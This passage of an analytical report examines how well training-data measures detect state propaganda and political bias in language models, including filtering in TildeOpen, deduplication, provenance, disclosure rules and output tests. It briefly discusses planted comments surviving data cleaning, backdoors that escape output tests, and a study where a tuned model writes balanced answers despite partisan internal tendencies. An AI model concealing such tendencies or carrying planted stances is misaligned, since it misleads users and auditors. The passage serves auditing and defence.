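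The remaining Russian text comes to 77.5 billion tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of the corpus. The deletion would hardly matter under a limit on corpus share, but it may have removed most of the Russian text about the war in Ukraine.

They justify this with an argument about on-topic share. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison and restricts favourable discussion of LGBT people, so Russian-language text on these subjects is likely to be one-sided. They argue that texts in the other languages come from places where people can express several views.

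The method is crude because clusters group texts by subject, not by the side they take. Deleting the cluster about the war also deletes what Russian exiles and Russian-speaking Ukrainians wrote about it. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, such as those from forums. A model trained this way would have to answer questions in Russian about the war mainly from text in other languages. Churina and colleagues found that changes in one language carry over only partly to another.

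Nobody knows whether the filtering worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a version of TildeOpen without it or test the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda, and say suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. A first check would be to ask TildeOpen about Ukraine in Russian, Latvian and English, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on unfiltered Russian text.

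### What other measures can detect

Deduplication finds copied text, which helps when one side has republished the same article. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* notes that deduplicated corpora still contain near-copies, reworded templates and pages that repeat the same content. When Graf and colleagues simulated comments planted on other people's websites, removing duplicate documents did not change how many survived, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' study, about two thirds of planted claims survived this rewriting.

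Provenance records list where each document came from. The Chinese standard already requires them for data that developers collect themselves. If researchers later expose a propaganda network, a developer with good records can find and remove everything collected from its sites. But the records don't identify text that a visitor posted in a comment or that a blogger copied from a ministry.

Public disclosure lets outsiders look for such sources, but the EU's disclosure rules mainly cover the largest ones. Small companies have to list only the top 5% of website domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For some privately obtained datasets, a general description is enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summaries mainly as a help to copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used a particular website. The summaries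 don't show how the text on a subject divides between opposing positions, which someone studying stances needs to know.

Repeated tests of a model's answers avoid most of these problems because they measure the stance itself, and they are fairly precise. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement from 72 prompts. For a model that supported a policy half the time, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if all the answers were independent. The margin would be about 12 points if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because there would be only 72 independent results. The true margin should lie somewhere between, so varying the prompts is more useful than repeating them.

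Testing in several languages can reveal differences that an English test would miss. A follow-up to the study of state media repeated its comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern, according to Good Authority. An auditor could run this test on any public model without seeing the training data.

Output tests can't show where a stance came from, and they miss backdoors unless the auditor uses the trigger. A model may also give balanced answers in a test and lean to one side after further training. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal activity of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in partisan directions. On political prompts, the base model's text shifted in those directions, while the tuned model kept writing balanced answers. So balanced text is weak evidence that a model has no internal partisan tendencies.

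| Measure | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on on-topic share | One-sided text on a listed subject | Unlisted subjects, and influence from other topics |
| Deduplication | Copied text | The same claim in new words |
| Provenance records | Everything from a known source | Copies and comments on other sites |
| Topic-level filtering | Text on chosen subjects | Which side each text takes |
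| Public disclosure | Large sources | Small sources, and the balance between sides |
| Repeated output tests | A lean in the answers, whatever its cause | The cause, hidden triggers and untested questions |

The measures work better together. An auditor could use an output test to find that a model leans one way on a border dispute in one language, then search the corpus for text about that dispute and use provenance records to see who published it. Testing first also avoids the sampling problem, because the auditor knows which subject to look for before reading any documents.

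### Using the rules to enforce an official line

A government could use any of these measures to favour its own position. China's standard does so through both its ceiling and its output tests. Lists of banned websites can do the same. Bergmanis and colleagues describe excluding outlets under EU sanctions as a legal obligation and not an editorial choice, so officials made part of the selection for them. Those outlets are organs of a state at war with its neighbour, but a different government could ban its domestic critics, and the same filter would remove them from the training data.

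Output tests carry the same risk when the government defines the passing answer. US purchasing rules require models to be truthful and politically neutral. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds that models should "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That standard is sensible for contested claims, but someone still has to judge which information is reliable. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reports that the guidance also directs companies seeking federal contracts to measure their models' political bias.

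In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), who work for a free-speech think tank, see similar dangers in Europe. The Dutch data protection authority had warned that chatbots gave biased voting advice and suggested this might violate the AI Act. The two writers ask why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard of neutrality than a newspaper. They also point to Turkey, where a court partly blocked the chatbot Grok in July 2025 for insulting President Erdoğan and the country's founder.

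Leaving training data alone has risks too, because states can still influence it by publishing. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Waight and colleagues worry that political actors will put more material online once they see that it affects models. They want developers to examine their training data more carefully in every language, which doesn't require a government to decide what the data should contain.

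Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt prefer many models, including open ones, with different assumptions to one official definition of balance. With many models, no single authority or company could control what all of them assert. But more models won't necessarily mean more views if their developers all get their training data from the same web. The pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined came from three developers, but the stances in them on the eight policies were very similar.
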